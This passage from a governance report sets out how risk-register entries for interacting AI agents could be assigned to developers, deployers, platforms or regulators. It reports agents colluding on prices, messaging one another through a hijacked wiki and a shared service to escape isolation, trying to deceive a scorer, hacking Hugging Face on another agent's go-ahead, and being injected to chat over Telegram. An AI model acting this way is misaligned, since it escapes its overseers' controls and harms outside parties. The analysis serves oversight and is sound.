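A joint test can supply some of the missing numbers. Reid and colleagues describe an agreement that requires every participant to take part, with a shared framework that provides a realistic test environment. On a marketplace, the operator could simulate the buyers while sellers enter the agents they use in the live market.

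For the charger entry, the operator could run the market in three ways. It would first let all ten agents react to one another, then test each agent against nine fixed prices. The sorting test compares these two results. Third, the operator would force one agent to cut its price and record how quickly the others follow. It would repeat each setup many times, rewording the agents' instructions in some runs without changing their meaning. If the rewording changes the price a lot, the result is too fragile to support a narrow range.

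Suppose the price ends above $10.50 in 12 of 40 runs with all ten agents and in none of the runs with fixed prices. The entry could then record that harm followed in 30% of simulated markets when the conditions held, and its sorting-test field could change from "judgement" to "comparison". The entry still could not give 30% as the chance of harm in the real market.

Reid and colleagues suggest that participants share the results. Competing sellers need to be careful, because a record of how a rival's agent responds to price cuts is commercially sensitive and could help them coordinate. An independent tester could give each seller its own results and publish only figures for the whole market.

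If a joint test isn't possible, a firm can build plausible counterparties, including copies of its own agent. Reid and colleagues consider this less valid because the result depends on the firm's guesses about everyone else. Copies can help find shared blind spots, but they may coordinate more easily than agents designed by different firms. The entry should state which counterparties the firm used.

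### Three entries that fail

The following invented entries would look acceptable in many registers.

> Multi-agent risk: AI agents may interact in unexpected ways. Likelihood: medium. Severity: high. Control: monitoring. Owner: AI team.

This entry does not name an event, the agents involved or the medium through which they interact, so nobody could tell whether the risk had occurred, and the AI team does not know what to monitor. Without a defined event, the "medium" rating is not an estimate of anything in particular. The entry will probably stay open for years while real failures go into other entries. It needs replacing with one entry for each event that could harm somebody.

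> Ordering agent fails. Likelihood: 1% of days. Severity: minor, because staff can order by hand. Control: backup agent. Owner: pharmacy manager.

This is a good entry for one pharmacy on an ordinary day. But when 50 pharmacies fail together, the wholesaler may not be able to answer the phone, and the backup agent may run on the same model that failed. The pharmacy should keep this entry and link it to another that records the shared model, the number of pharmacies that depend on it and the estimate of 1.8 days a year.

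> Ten pricing agents raise the price of chargers. Each breaks its pricing rules in 1% of tests, so the chance that all ten break them is 0.01¹⁰. Control: agents ignore rivals' prices. Control owner: marketplace. Status: closed.

Multiplying the agents' separate failure rates has no meaning here, because the agents respond to one another and the price can rise without any of them breaking a rule. The result, one chance in a hundred billion billion, therefore does not justify closing the entry. The control also has the wrong owner, because the marketplace cannot rewrite a seller's instructions to its agent. It can only change how much of the rivals' prices that agent sees.

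## Choosing the holder, and the case for the model developer

In the phone-charger entry, the holder field reads "to be agreed". The guidance from NIST and the UK Ministry of Defence does not settle who the holder should be, because agents from different organisations have no common manager. Three questions can narrow the choice: who can see the risk, who can act on it, and who answers for the harm. These questions and the method of combining the answers are a proposal, not published guidance.

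### Three questions

A party can see a risk if it can keep calculating the entry's population indicator from information it receives or has a right to ask for. In the example of the 50 pharmacies whose ordering agents run on one model, each pharmacy knows whether its own agent failed. The wholesaler can count the missing orders, and the model developer can look for the fault the agents share.

A party can act on a risk to the extent that the estimate would fall if that party did everything in its power and nobody else did anything. A pharmacy that moved to another model would protect its own patients, but the other 49 agents would still fail together. The developer could remove the shared fault for all 50.

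A party answers for the harm if a victim, a court or a regulator would turn to it. A patient who goes without medicine will complain to the pharmacy, which may then have a claim against whoever supplied the agent. An emergent harm such as the charger's price may leave nobody to turn to, because no seller broke a rule.

### When the answers point to different parties

In the pharmacies' case, each question points to a different party, and the three answers should not carry equal weight. The holder has to see the indicator, because otherwise it cannot keep the entry current. The power to act matters less, since the entry can name a control owner for each measure. The duty to answer matters because a party with nothing at stake has little reason to chase a late control owner.

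This suggests an order of work:

1. List the parties that can see the indicator, or could see it under a realistic data-sharing agreement.
2. Remove any party that owes nothing to the people harmed and has no influence over the control owners.
3. From the rest, choose the party that answers for the largest part of the harm. If two are equal, choose the one that can do more about it.
4. Name the others as control owners, and write down what each must send to the holder and how often.

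The step that removes parties exists because outsiders sometimes notice a risk first. According to *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, an article on the technology news site TNW, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI or the EU's AI Office did. For a while, the researchers knew the most about the problem, but they could not stop the agents and had no duty to the wiki's owner. Their role was to report it to someone who could keep an entry.

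If no party passes both of the first two steps, the entry still needs a provisional holder and a note of what that holder cannot see. If the party with the best view of the harm also profits from it, that party can hold the entry as long as somebody else checks its figures.

### Why the developer is a strong candidate

The developer's best claim to hold the register is that it is well placed to notice faults its customers share. Suppose an update makes a model misread one date format, which spoils one task in 10,000. A firm whose agents do 200 tasks a day sees the error about once every 50 days and will probably treat each case as an isolated slip. If 5,000 such firms use the model, the fault causes about 100 errors a day. Only the developer deals with all 5,000 firms, so nobody else is likely to notice the pattern. The developer still has to hear about the errors, because a wrong date can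 look normal in the model's output.

The developer can then correct the model once, instead of 5,000 firms each adding a warning to their agents' instructions. Such warnings often do little, as Huang and colleagues found with the shared queue for computing time. Changing the model can also alter how an agent treats other agents in general, for example whether it obeys a message from an agent it doesn't know. A bad update is dangerous because it also spreads everywhere, so the entry should list a gradual release among its controls.

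A developer can also test its agents together before any customer does, without needing anyone's permission. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents that led to coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Current agents cooperate well when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and reply. They do worse with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear chain of command. The paper adds that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into bad results across a population. A pharmacy could hardly run such experiments, and it could not correct the model afterwards.

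### What the EU Code asks developers to list

Some developers already have a duty to keep something like a risk register. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most advanced models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

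The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, sets out two ways for a risk to get onto a provider's list. Four risks are always on it:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

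The provider must also look for others, by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then analysing the nature and sources of each. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the chain of firms that use the model.

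In this scheme, interaction between AI systems is a source of risk. Samwald and colleagues list "colluding" with other AI systems, and miscoordination or conflict with them, among the model tendencies that a provider should consider. A separate list of circumstances includes interactions with other AI systems and the number of businesses and people who use the model. The chapter defines a source as a factor that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or with others, which is close to what this report means by a risk factor in a register. When a provider that follows the Code analyses a risk such as loss of control, it therefore has to consider whether its agents might collude, but it does not have to open an entry for collusion itself.

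The charger's price would probably not qualify as a systemic risk. Older pricing software has raised margins at German petrol stations, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The pharmacies' shared failure may not qualify either, since a modest model could cause it. But the Code treats wide reach as contributing to systemic risk and mentions critical sectors and economic security as areas to consider, so a cautious provider might list the failure anyway. The duty is much firmer for agents that attack computer systems together, because cyberattacks are always on the Code's list.

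The European Commission's preliminary view is that the AI Act's rules for models and systems also apply to agents. It cites the Code's point on interactions with other AI systems as relevant to agents.

Once a risk is on the list, the Code's requirements cover much of what a register entry contains, but they leave gaps where the agents belong to other organisations.

| Part of the entry | What the Code requires of the provider | Gap for an interaction risk |
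|---|---|---|
| Event and conditions | Scenarios for each systemic risk | Interaction need not have its own scenario |
| Likelihood and severity | An estimate of both, as a score, grid or distribution | The provider may not know what a failure costs its customers |
| Agents and boundary | A description of how AI systems use the model | Only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" |
| Population indicator | Monitoring after release | Must cover whole AI systems only if the provider supplies or runs them |
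| Controls | Suitable safety measures; examples include identifying models and monitoring incidents among agents | Measures for groups of agents are examples, not requirements |
| Owner | Responsibility for risks assigned to executives and managers | Responsibility stops at the provider's own staff |
| Review | An updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Changes in other developers' models need not trigger a review |

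The Code's ownership rules are stricter than those of many registers. In the arrangement it presumes to be sufficient, executives in charge of research or products own the risks, and someone with no responsibility for that business monitors how they manage them. Providers also commit to reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. TNW reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

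### What developers record now

The largest developers keep long records. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety report on that model is 217 pages long. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and the safeguards around it.

The main judgements in these records concern one model at a time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 assesses the model's abilities in biology, chemistry, AI research and hacking, and the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions. It also covers how the model behaves when it writes code or operates a computer as an agent, including how well it resists hidden instructions. OpenAI's card for two models released together, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates each model separately. Astra reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and Sol does not.

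A rating for one model does not suit a risk that depends on how many copies are running and who else is present. Under the Code, providers normally define risk levels by a model's capabilities, but they may choose another criterion for a risk outside the four compulsory ones. For an interaction risk, that could be how often the model's agents obey unauthorised messages from other agents. Providers may also write a single report on several models if one model's assessment makes no sense without the others.

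### Seven hundred agents and one developer

A case in July 2026 shows what such an entry would need to cover. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking exercises within its own systems and intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that the agents got round both restrictions through a shared service that installed software for them, where they left messages that other agents could read. Many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

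Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The trouble began with 198 impossible tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The effort was pointless because the agents already had a way to produce the right answers, and OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to avoid.

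Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some took on work that would not help with their own tasks. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no authority to attack another company's systems. A second agent posted a go-ahead on a shared board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

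By the sorting test, this is mainly an amplified harm, though that is a judgement because nobody compared these runs with runs in which the agents could not communicate. Single agents also broke rules. On 9 July, one broke into an application on another company's cloud service while searching for answers. OpenAI would therefore need an ordinary entry for agents that break rules when a task is impossible, and a linked entry for agents that draw one another into doing so.

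The evidence has limits too. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and their data missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI defined the scope, which left out the quality of its safeguards. Most of what is known about the failure of those safeguards comes from OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI is the clear holder

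The answer to all three questions is OpenAI. It had the messages, the agents' written reasoning and the logs of its own systems, so it could see the whole group. It could also act on every agent. It stopped the runs, locked away the main model, tightened the isolation between agents and began training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is accountable for the harm because it ran the tests, and it has written that the incident "should never have occurred".

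Two models took part, but this does not complicate the choice of holder because both belonged to OpenAI, and one entry could cover them. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity and an internal model for most of the rest.

Other parties would still own some controls. Hugging Face had to repair flaws in its own systems and should record the threat of intrusion by outside agents in its own register. The maker of the software-installation service had to fix a flaw that OpenAI reported.

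Having a clear holder for the register does not guarantee that anyone acts. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May, and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. The leaders who dealt with a security incident in the same service on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and on 8 July an agent started a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

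The July team might have seen the May observation if an entry had named the service as the agents' shared medium. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not been using its monitors on these tests.

It was unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the incident. According to TNW, the AI Act's reporting duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. The Commission heard about the incident anyway. The Financial Express quotes officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during tests, each informed them before the incidents became public. A register should therefore cover a developer's internal models even where the law may not.

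### The same conduct by agents of five developers

Suppose instead that the 1,200 agents came from five developers, 240 from each, and met on a public website like the German wiki. Each developer's agents include 140 of the 700 attackers.

| Question | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the risk? | The developer has every agent's reasoning and messages | Each has the reasoning of its own 240 agents; the website has the messages but not the reasoning |
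| Who can act on it? | The developer can stop all 700 attackers | Each can stop 140, which leaves 560 |
| Who answers for the harm? | The developer that ran the tests | Each can argue that another's agents planned the attack or gave the go-ahead |

The last argument would be hard to settle. If one company's agent gives the go-ahead and another company's agent obeys, each developer has only its own agent's reasoning. Investigators would need access to both companies and probably to all five. The three researchers needed repeated visits to reconstruct events at a single, cooperative developer.

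Each developer could also write an entry that was accurate but greatly understated the risk. If it saw 140 of its agents probing another company's systems, it might not know about the other 560, or that its own agents were following somebody else's plan. A developer can train its own agents to ignore messages from strangers, which would help, but the other four companies' agents could still recruit one another. No developer in this case meets the test for holding the whole entry, so each would have to record its own agents' part and link it to an entry that somebody else holds.

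### What a developer cannot see or control

The five-developer case is close to how marketplaces ordinarily work. A developer that supplies six of the ten charger sellers cannot see the other four agents or any older repricing program. Finding out whether its own six customers compete could also cause legal trouble, because a supplier that gathers prices and costs from rival sellers, even to look for collusion, comes close to the information sharing at issue in the US case against RealPage.

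Private deployments further limit what the developer can see. A bank may run a model on its own servers, or under a contract that stops the developer from keeping any record of its use. The developer can still test the model and issue updates, but it learns of failures only when the bank chooses to report them. Under the Code, providers should make such reporting easier for customers and other third parties.

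The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, also loses the power to correct the fault. It can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone install it or withdraw the copies already in use, which other firms may have altered. The Code suggests monitoring public forums and software collections for signs of trouble, but this will not show the developer how many agents run on the model.

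A developer also does not control the place where agents meet, so it cannot make a marketplace update its price list once a day or require sellers to join a test. It could train its model to try lower prices more often, but sellers who earned less as a result could switch to a competitor's model.

The developer also has a conflict of interest. One control for a correlated failure is for some customers to switch to another company's model, and a developer has little reason to recommend this or to give the risk a high rating. Someone outside the company should therefore check any entry whose controls would mean losing customers.

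Even with these limits, the developer is the best holder for interactions among agents it runs itself. It is also a good holder for faults in its model that affect many customers at once, if others supply part of the estimate. It may be able to work out how often the 50 ordering agents will fail together, but unless someone tells it, it will not know that they all serve pharmacies in one region or how long patients there can wait for their medicine.

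## When deployers or platform operators should hold the entry

The main argument for having the deployer hold an entry is that it has local knowledge the model developer lacks. The platform operator has less of this knowledge, but it can watch all the agents that interact on its platform and slow them down.

### What the deployer controls

A deployer chooses the agent's task, how much it may do without approval and which counterparties it may deal with. Reid and colleagues report that agents from Pactum, a company that automates purchasing, already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within fixed limits, although people still negotiate for the suppliers. A firm in Walmart's position can tighten those limits or stop the agent without asking anyone. It also knows what a bad deal would cost, and a supplier or customer with a complaint will normally contact it first.

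An invented case from the same study illustrates how much a deployer can prevent alone. A buyer lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During a negotiation lasting a few days, the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller is another company, so the buyer cannot undo the order alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agent committed would have stopped the order.

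Under the sorting test, this is an ordinary fault, because the agent would have overspent just as easily with a human seller. The buyer should keep the entry in its own register, even though the marketplace can own one of the controls, such as a day's delay before an order becomes binding.

The deployer is in a much weaker position when the harm depends on other firms' agents. It can see its own agents but not the pattern they form with the others, which is the monitoring gap in the kettle example. Its restraint may also achieve little. Suppose ten farms use agents to draw water from a reservoir that refills by 1,000 units a day, and each agent takes 120. If one farm halves its use, the total falls only from 1,200 to 1,140, and the reservoir still empties. Reid and colleagues expect an organisation that restrains its agents to lose out quickly to those that don't, so they want the shared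 rules to enforce any limit.

### What the platform operator can see and stop

The operator can set message formats, delay transactions, limit how often agents act and suspend an agent. It can also compare all the participants at once. Reid and colleagues describe a market such as home energy, where a few companies sell much the same service and many customers' agents look for the cheapest. A small price cut brings a rush of new customers, the seller raises its price, and the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then does the same.

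Suppose 60,000 households' agents switch energy supplier through one comparison site on the same day. Each energy company sees only its own customers arriving or leaving, while the site sees all the switches. If the site spread them evenly over 30 days, the companies would handle 2,000 a day and have less reason to change their prices suddenly, but households would pay their old price for about two more weeks on average. Only the site can weigh that cost against the benefit and spread out the switches for everyone, and it should record the cost next to the control.

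The operator also has incomplete information. It doesn't have the sellers' costs or instructions, and it may know nothing about their behaviour on other sites. Agents can communicate outside the platform too. Zenity Labs, a security company, used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and answer messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. If two trading agents moved their conversation to an outside channel, the marketplace would record the deal but not how they reached it.

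Even so, the marketplace is the best private holder for the phone-charger entry, whose holder is still "to be agreed". It can calculate the price indicator every week and change the rules for all ten sellers. Each seller controls only one agent and is responsible for about a tenth of the overcharge. Whether the marketplace can be trusted with the entry depends on how it earns its money.

### Entries in each governance tier

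Reid and colleagues set out who can act on each risk in each tier. The table extends their account to register entries, but this extension is a proposal and not part of their guidance.

| Tier | Deployer's register | Platform operator's register | What may go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The whole entry: every agent, the files and messages that connect them, and all the controls | None, because the firm runs the whole system; an outside supplier can own controls | Little, if the firm logs every handoff |
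| Federated | Its own agents' instructions, limits and model versions; its incidents; a link to the shared entry | The shared entry: the population indicator, a count of agents, joint tests and the power to pause | Costs and agents' reasoning, unless the rules require firms to share them |
| Open | The counterparties and tools its agents may use, the most it could lose to them, and whatever it cannot verify | Operators of shared services, such as tool directories, record faults in their own service | The pattern across all the agents |

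In the singular tier, the firm should decide in advance who answers for the result. Even a complete log may contain no decisive mistake, because harm can come from a combination of reasonable steps. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability to a role, such as the system's owner, without waiting for an investigation to find the agent at fault. They also recommend a separate, lasting identity for each running copy of an agent. If five copies share one account, nobody can tell from the log which one placed an order.

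In some federated systems, the firms write the rules among themselves and there is no operator, so nobody holds the shared entry by default. Their agreement should name a holder and require every firm to report incidents to it, because a failure that starts in one firm may become visible only in another.

For the open tier, the entry should focus on exposure, because the number of agents means little there. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could connect more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. A firm that counts the agents endorsing a new supplier might be counting one person many times. But it can limit how much it risks on any unverified counterparty. If its agent may spend at most $200 with each unknown seller and $2,000 a week across all of them, the firm can record a maximum direct loss even though the likelihood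 is unknown.

### How railways hand over a hazard

When two companies share a hazard, each can assume the other is dealing with it. EU rail law has a procedure for this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, as amended in 2015. The company that wants to change the railway, known as the proposer, runs the process and keeps a record of each hazard, its origin, the measures against it, the assumptions behind the analysis and who must control it. The proposer also coordinates how hazards are managed where companies' work meets.

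Suppose a train operator wants to run heavier trains, which need more distance to stop:

1. The operator records the hazard that a train could pass a red signal, because the spacing of the signals assumes lighter trains.
2. It finds that the remedy is to move the signals, which only the track owner can do.
3. It asks the track owner to take over the hazard. The transfer needs the track owner's agreement.
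4. The track owner evaluates the risk for itself, and all the companies concerned agree on the solution. Until then, the operator's record may not show the hazard as controlled.
5. If they cannot agree, the operator, as proposer, has to find a solution. It might run the heavier trains more slowly.

Under the military hazard log described earlier, anyone who finds another party's hazard must pass on the information and make a note. The rail rule is stricter, because the hazard stays open in the sender's record until the other company has done its part. This prevents the situation in the kettle example, where each party could say that the entry belonged with another. The proposer also may not give a company a safety duty outside its "domain of control", so a marketplace that adopted the rule could not make a seller responsible for the other nine sellers' prices.

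The procedure also covers measures that later prove inadequate. Whoever discovers the problem tells the proposer, and the proposer tells the company that carries out the measure. That company must then warn everyone it knows to be affected, including users of other systems with the same measure. For AI agents, a software supplier that finds a fault in its spending check would have to tell every customer that relies on the check.

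A rail company that proposes a significant change has to justify it before it is accepted. A market of agents has no such proposer, and a seller can update its pricing agent overnight. The nearest equivalent would make each deployer the proposer for changes to its own agent and the marketplace the proposer for changes to the shared rules. The marketplace would also need to track the total number of changes, because small ones can add up. The European Commission's test for a significant change takes account of recent changes that seemed too small to count. If ten sellers each make one minor update a month, the market changes 120 times a year, but each seller counts only its own 12 updates.

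### Bridging documents offshore

In offshore drilling, an oil company hires a contractor that owns the rig. Each company has its own safety management system, so they may have to work together under different safety rules. In many places they must also produce a safety case, a document showing that the operation is safe enough.

The undated *Guidelines for the Preparation and Submission of Mobile Offshore Drilling Unit Safety Cases* divide the safety case for a mobile rig into two parts. One covers the vessel, and the other is a bridging document that gives information about the site and explains how the two companies' safety systems fit together. WorkSafe, Western Australia's safety regulator, also has a guide to writing bridging documents for simultaneous operations, where different jobs go on at the same time.

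This arrangement saves work because the vessel's part can stay much the same from one well to the next while the bridging document changes with the site and the client. A firm with a trading agent could similarly keep one full entry for the agent and add a short document for each important counterparty. That document might specify whose definition of "delivered" applies, who can cancel an order and whom to call if the agents disagree.

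*Bridging Documents* (2015), a slide presentation on the website of the International Association of Drilling Contractors, recommends drafting with a clear hierarchy, named responsibilities and simple definitions. It also advises against "incorporation", which means making other documents part of the agreement. This matters for agents because a firm that incorporated its partner's whole AI policy into a contract could break the contract by missing a training course that the policy requires.

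### A joint entry for two firms whose agents trade

Suppose a bicycle maker's buying agent orders tyres from a wholesaler's sales agent about 500 times a year. Both agents use a form with a "delivery date" field. The maker's agent treats this as the day the tyres arrive, and the wholesaler's agent treats it as the day they leave the warehouse. Shipping takes three days, so the tyres arrive three days later than the maker's agent expects. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and warn that a structured form does not prevent it.

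Most orders have enough slack that the difference does not matter. If 2% do not, the assembly line stops for a day ten times a year, which costs the maker $80,000 at $8,000 a day.

The entry below uses the rail rule for transfers and the offshore advice on drafting. The firms and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agents agree an order but attach different meanings to its delivery date |
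| Consequence | Tyres arrive three days late and the assembly line stops |
| Sorting test | Passes, on judgement; emergent, because each agent follows its own firm's definition |
| Agents and boundary | The maker's buying agent, the wholesaler's sales agent, and any replacement for either |
| Shared medium | The order form |
| Indicator | Share of orders that arrive after the date in the maker's system; calculated monthly |
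| What each party can see | Maker: stock levels and stopped lines. Wholesaler: dispatch dates and shipping times. Neither: the other agent's instructions |
| Estimate | Ten stopped days a year, or $80,000 |
| Prevention control | Define the date as arrival at the maker's factory. Owner: wholesaler, which must change its agent |
| Recovery control | Each agent restates the order in full, and either firm can cancel within 24 hours. Owners: both |
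| Assurance control | Twenty test orders after either firm changes its agent. Owner: maker |
| Holder | Maker |
| Transfer | Proposed to the wholesaler on 1 October 2026; not yet accepted |
| Disagreements | The supply contract overrides both firms' manuals; a named arbitrator decides if the firms cannot |
| Status | Open |

The maker holds the entry because it sees the late arrivals and bears the loss. It cannot close the entry just by emailing the wholesaler about dates. The wholesaler has to assess the change, for example by checking whether its other customers rely on the old meaning, and both firms have to accept the remedy. Until then, the maker could protect itself by keeping three more days of stock.

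In rail, the proposer has the duty to find a solution. Here the arbitrator takes that role because, in a trade between two independent firms, neither would readily let the other make the final decision.

Entries for pairs of firms work well for a few important trading partners, but the number of entries grows quickly as firms are added. Ten firms that all trade with one another form 45 pairs, and 50 firms form 1,225. Pairs are also the wrong unit for the charger market, where the price depends on all ten sellers together and rivals have good reason not to write joint documents about prices.

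### Sellers that gain from higher prices

In the phone-charger example, each seller takes in an extra $365,000 a year if sales hold. Reid and colleagues observe that collusion, unlike most agent failures, usually benefits the deployer at consumers' expense. They conclude that the shared agreement must make the controls compulsory. In their example, the marketplace bans price collusion by sellers and their agents. If monitoring of an agent's written reasoning reveals a plan to keep prices up, its firm must tell the marketplace and withdraw the agent. In case that monitoring misses the plan, the marketplace also looks for matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents involved.

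A duty to report is weak on its own, since a seller can avoid finding anything by not keeping its agent's written reasoning. The marketplace's rules should require sellers to keep this reasoning for a fixed period and let an independent reviewer sample it. However, Reid and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not match what the agent goes on to do, and that optimising an agent against the monitor could encourage it to collude in ways that are harder to detect.

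A false alarm can trigger automatic suspension, for example when ten sellers raise their prices together only because a component became more expensive. A first response that only blocks further automated increases, as in the charger entry, would do less damage in such cases.

### Platforms that take a share

Whether the marketplace gains from higher prices depends on its fee. Suppose it charges 10% of each sale. When the charger's price rises from $10 to $11 and sales stay at 10,000 a day, the marketplace's income from chargers rises by $365,000 a year. If sales fall by 5%, it still gains about $164,000. It loses money only if sales fall by more than about 9%. With a flat fee of $1 a sale, the same 5% fall would cost it $182,500 a year, so it would have a reason to keep prices down.

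The entry should therefore state how the holder earns its income. Income is a rough guide to the holder's incentives, because a marketplace with high prices may also lose customers who would have bought other things. The conflict of interest is sharper if the operator also sells chargers. Reid and colleagues treat a platform that brings its own agents as one more participant, so the operator's agents would face the same tests and suspensions as everyone else's.

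Under rail law, an independent assessor examines how the proposer managed the risk and writes a report. The proposer decides how to respond, but must document and justify any disagreement with the conclusions. A marketplace could hold the charger entry on the same terms, with an assessor who recalculates the indicator and reviews each decision not to act. The assessor's contract should not let the marketplace end it over an unwelcome report.

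A consumer group could do part of the check without the marketplace's cooperation by recording the public prices every week. It would lack the sellers' costs, which competition law makes difficult to share.

### What rivals may tell one another

If the ten sellers met to write the charger entry together, they would have to discuss prices, costs and their agents' instructions. That conversation could count as a concerted practice even if their agents had done nothing unlawful. Sending the data through the marketplace instead is not automatically safe either, as the RealPage case illustrates.

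The bicycle maker and the tyre wholesaler have fewer problems because they do not compete. But the wholesaler should not tell other bicycle makers what it learns in the joint test about how this customer buys.

If the sellers are rivals, each could send its change in costs to an independent accountant once a quarter, and the accountant could give the marketplace only the median. If prices rose by a dollar and the median is 40 cents, about 60 cents of the rise needs another explanation, and the marketplace has not learned any seller's costs. The group must be large enough, because with only two sellers, either could work out the other's figure from its own and the median. The marketplace should also keep the median from the sellers, who might use it to judge how far they could raise prices without an investigation.

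A seller could also prove that its costs rose by less than 50 cents without revealing them, though somebody would still have to check the accounts behind the claim. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that similarly let an agent show it has enough funds without disclosing its balance. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The trial was a response to privacy concerns and does not settle the competition question, so sellers would be wise to ask the competition authority before they start.

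### Liability for what a firm writes down

A written entry can later be evidence that a firm knew about a risk and did too little. IADC lists additional contract risk and an expanded standard of care among the legal dangers of bridging documents. A company that promises more than the law requires may have to meet that higher standard. IADC represents contractors, who have an interest in promising less, but the concern is reasonable.

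Rail law makes the proposer responsible for the risk assessment without changing anyone's civil liability. A joint entry can likewise state that the holder keeps the record without admitting fault. This statement would help in a dispute between the two firms, but it would not bind an injured customer or a court.

The legal position is least clear when agents choose one another. Suppose a travel company's agent asks a second company's agent to check visa rules, that agent calls a third company's translation agent, and the traveller misses the flight because of a bad translation. Srinivasan, a master's student in law writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog in June 2026, explains that existing law is hard to apply to such chains because product liability rules for components assume that somebody chose the parts in advance. Since January 2026, a Californian law, AB 316, has prevented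 companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not specify how to divide responsibility among the three companies.

Srinivasan's main concern is that, without a record of what passed between the agents, the traveller may be unable to prove whose agent caused the loss, and a court cannot divide the fault. A company that keeps no logs could do better in court than one that keeps them. Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to log every handoff, including which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. Srinivasan also calls for a standard identity that links each agent to its developer.

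Reid and colleagues suggest a way to combine such logs across companies. Each firm signs the records of its own agents with a cryptographic key, and a shared log makes later changes detectable. A signature commits the firm to its account of an action, but does not prove that the action happened.

For dividing the loss, Srinivasan offers three options, which would affect record-keeping differently:

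- **Joint and several liability** lets the traveller recover the full amount from any one company, which then has to pursue the others. Each company would want a good record of the others' part.
- **Proportional fault** gives each company a share according to its contribution. It depends on good logs, and without a duty to keep them, a company might gain by having none.
- **A rebuttable presumption** makes the developer of the agent that started the chain mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That developer would have a strong reason to keep logs, but the others would have less.

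The presumption looks most useful for a chain with a clear starting point. It would not help with the chargers, where no agent gave another a task.

An operator can also face claims for acting on an entry. If a marketplace pauses trading because an indicator has reached its trigger, sellers lose income, and some will say the alarm was false. The marketplace can reduce this risk by writing the power to pause into its terms. Those terms cover only its own sellers, but a failure may spread through several marketplaces or through a tool directory they all use. Reid and colleagues find that operators have no forum for deciding on a joint halt and no legal cover for acting together.

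## Registers held by sector authorities

A sector register records risks across one industry and is kept by the industry's regulator or a common body. The first main argument for it is that a regulator can coordinate firms more easily than they can coordinate themselves. Marketplace operators have no forum in which to agree a joint halt, and rival sellers cannot safely share cost data. A regulator can order every firm it licenses to hand over the same data, compare rivals without passing figures between them and impose a measure on all of them at once. The second is that a regulator starts with a fairly settled list of harms. A financial supervisor, for example, already knows that it should prevent bank failures, disorderly markets and losses to customers.

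By the three questions for choosing a holder, a regulator can see a great deal and act on many firms, but it only partly answers for the harm. An investor who loses money in a crash can rarely sue the regulator, though a parliament can call it to account. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, British MPs did this in January 2026, when the Treasury Committee reported that a "wait-and-see approach" to AI at the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was exposing the public to serious harm.

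Finance is the best place to examine the idea, because its supervisors already combine records from thousands of firms.

### How supervisors combine firms' technology contracts

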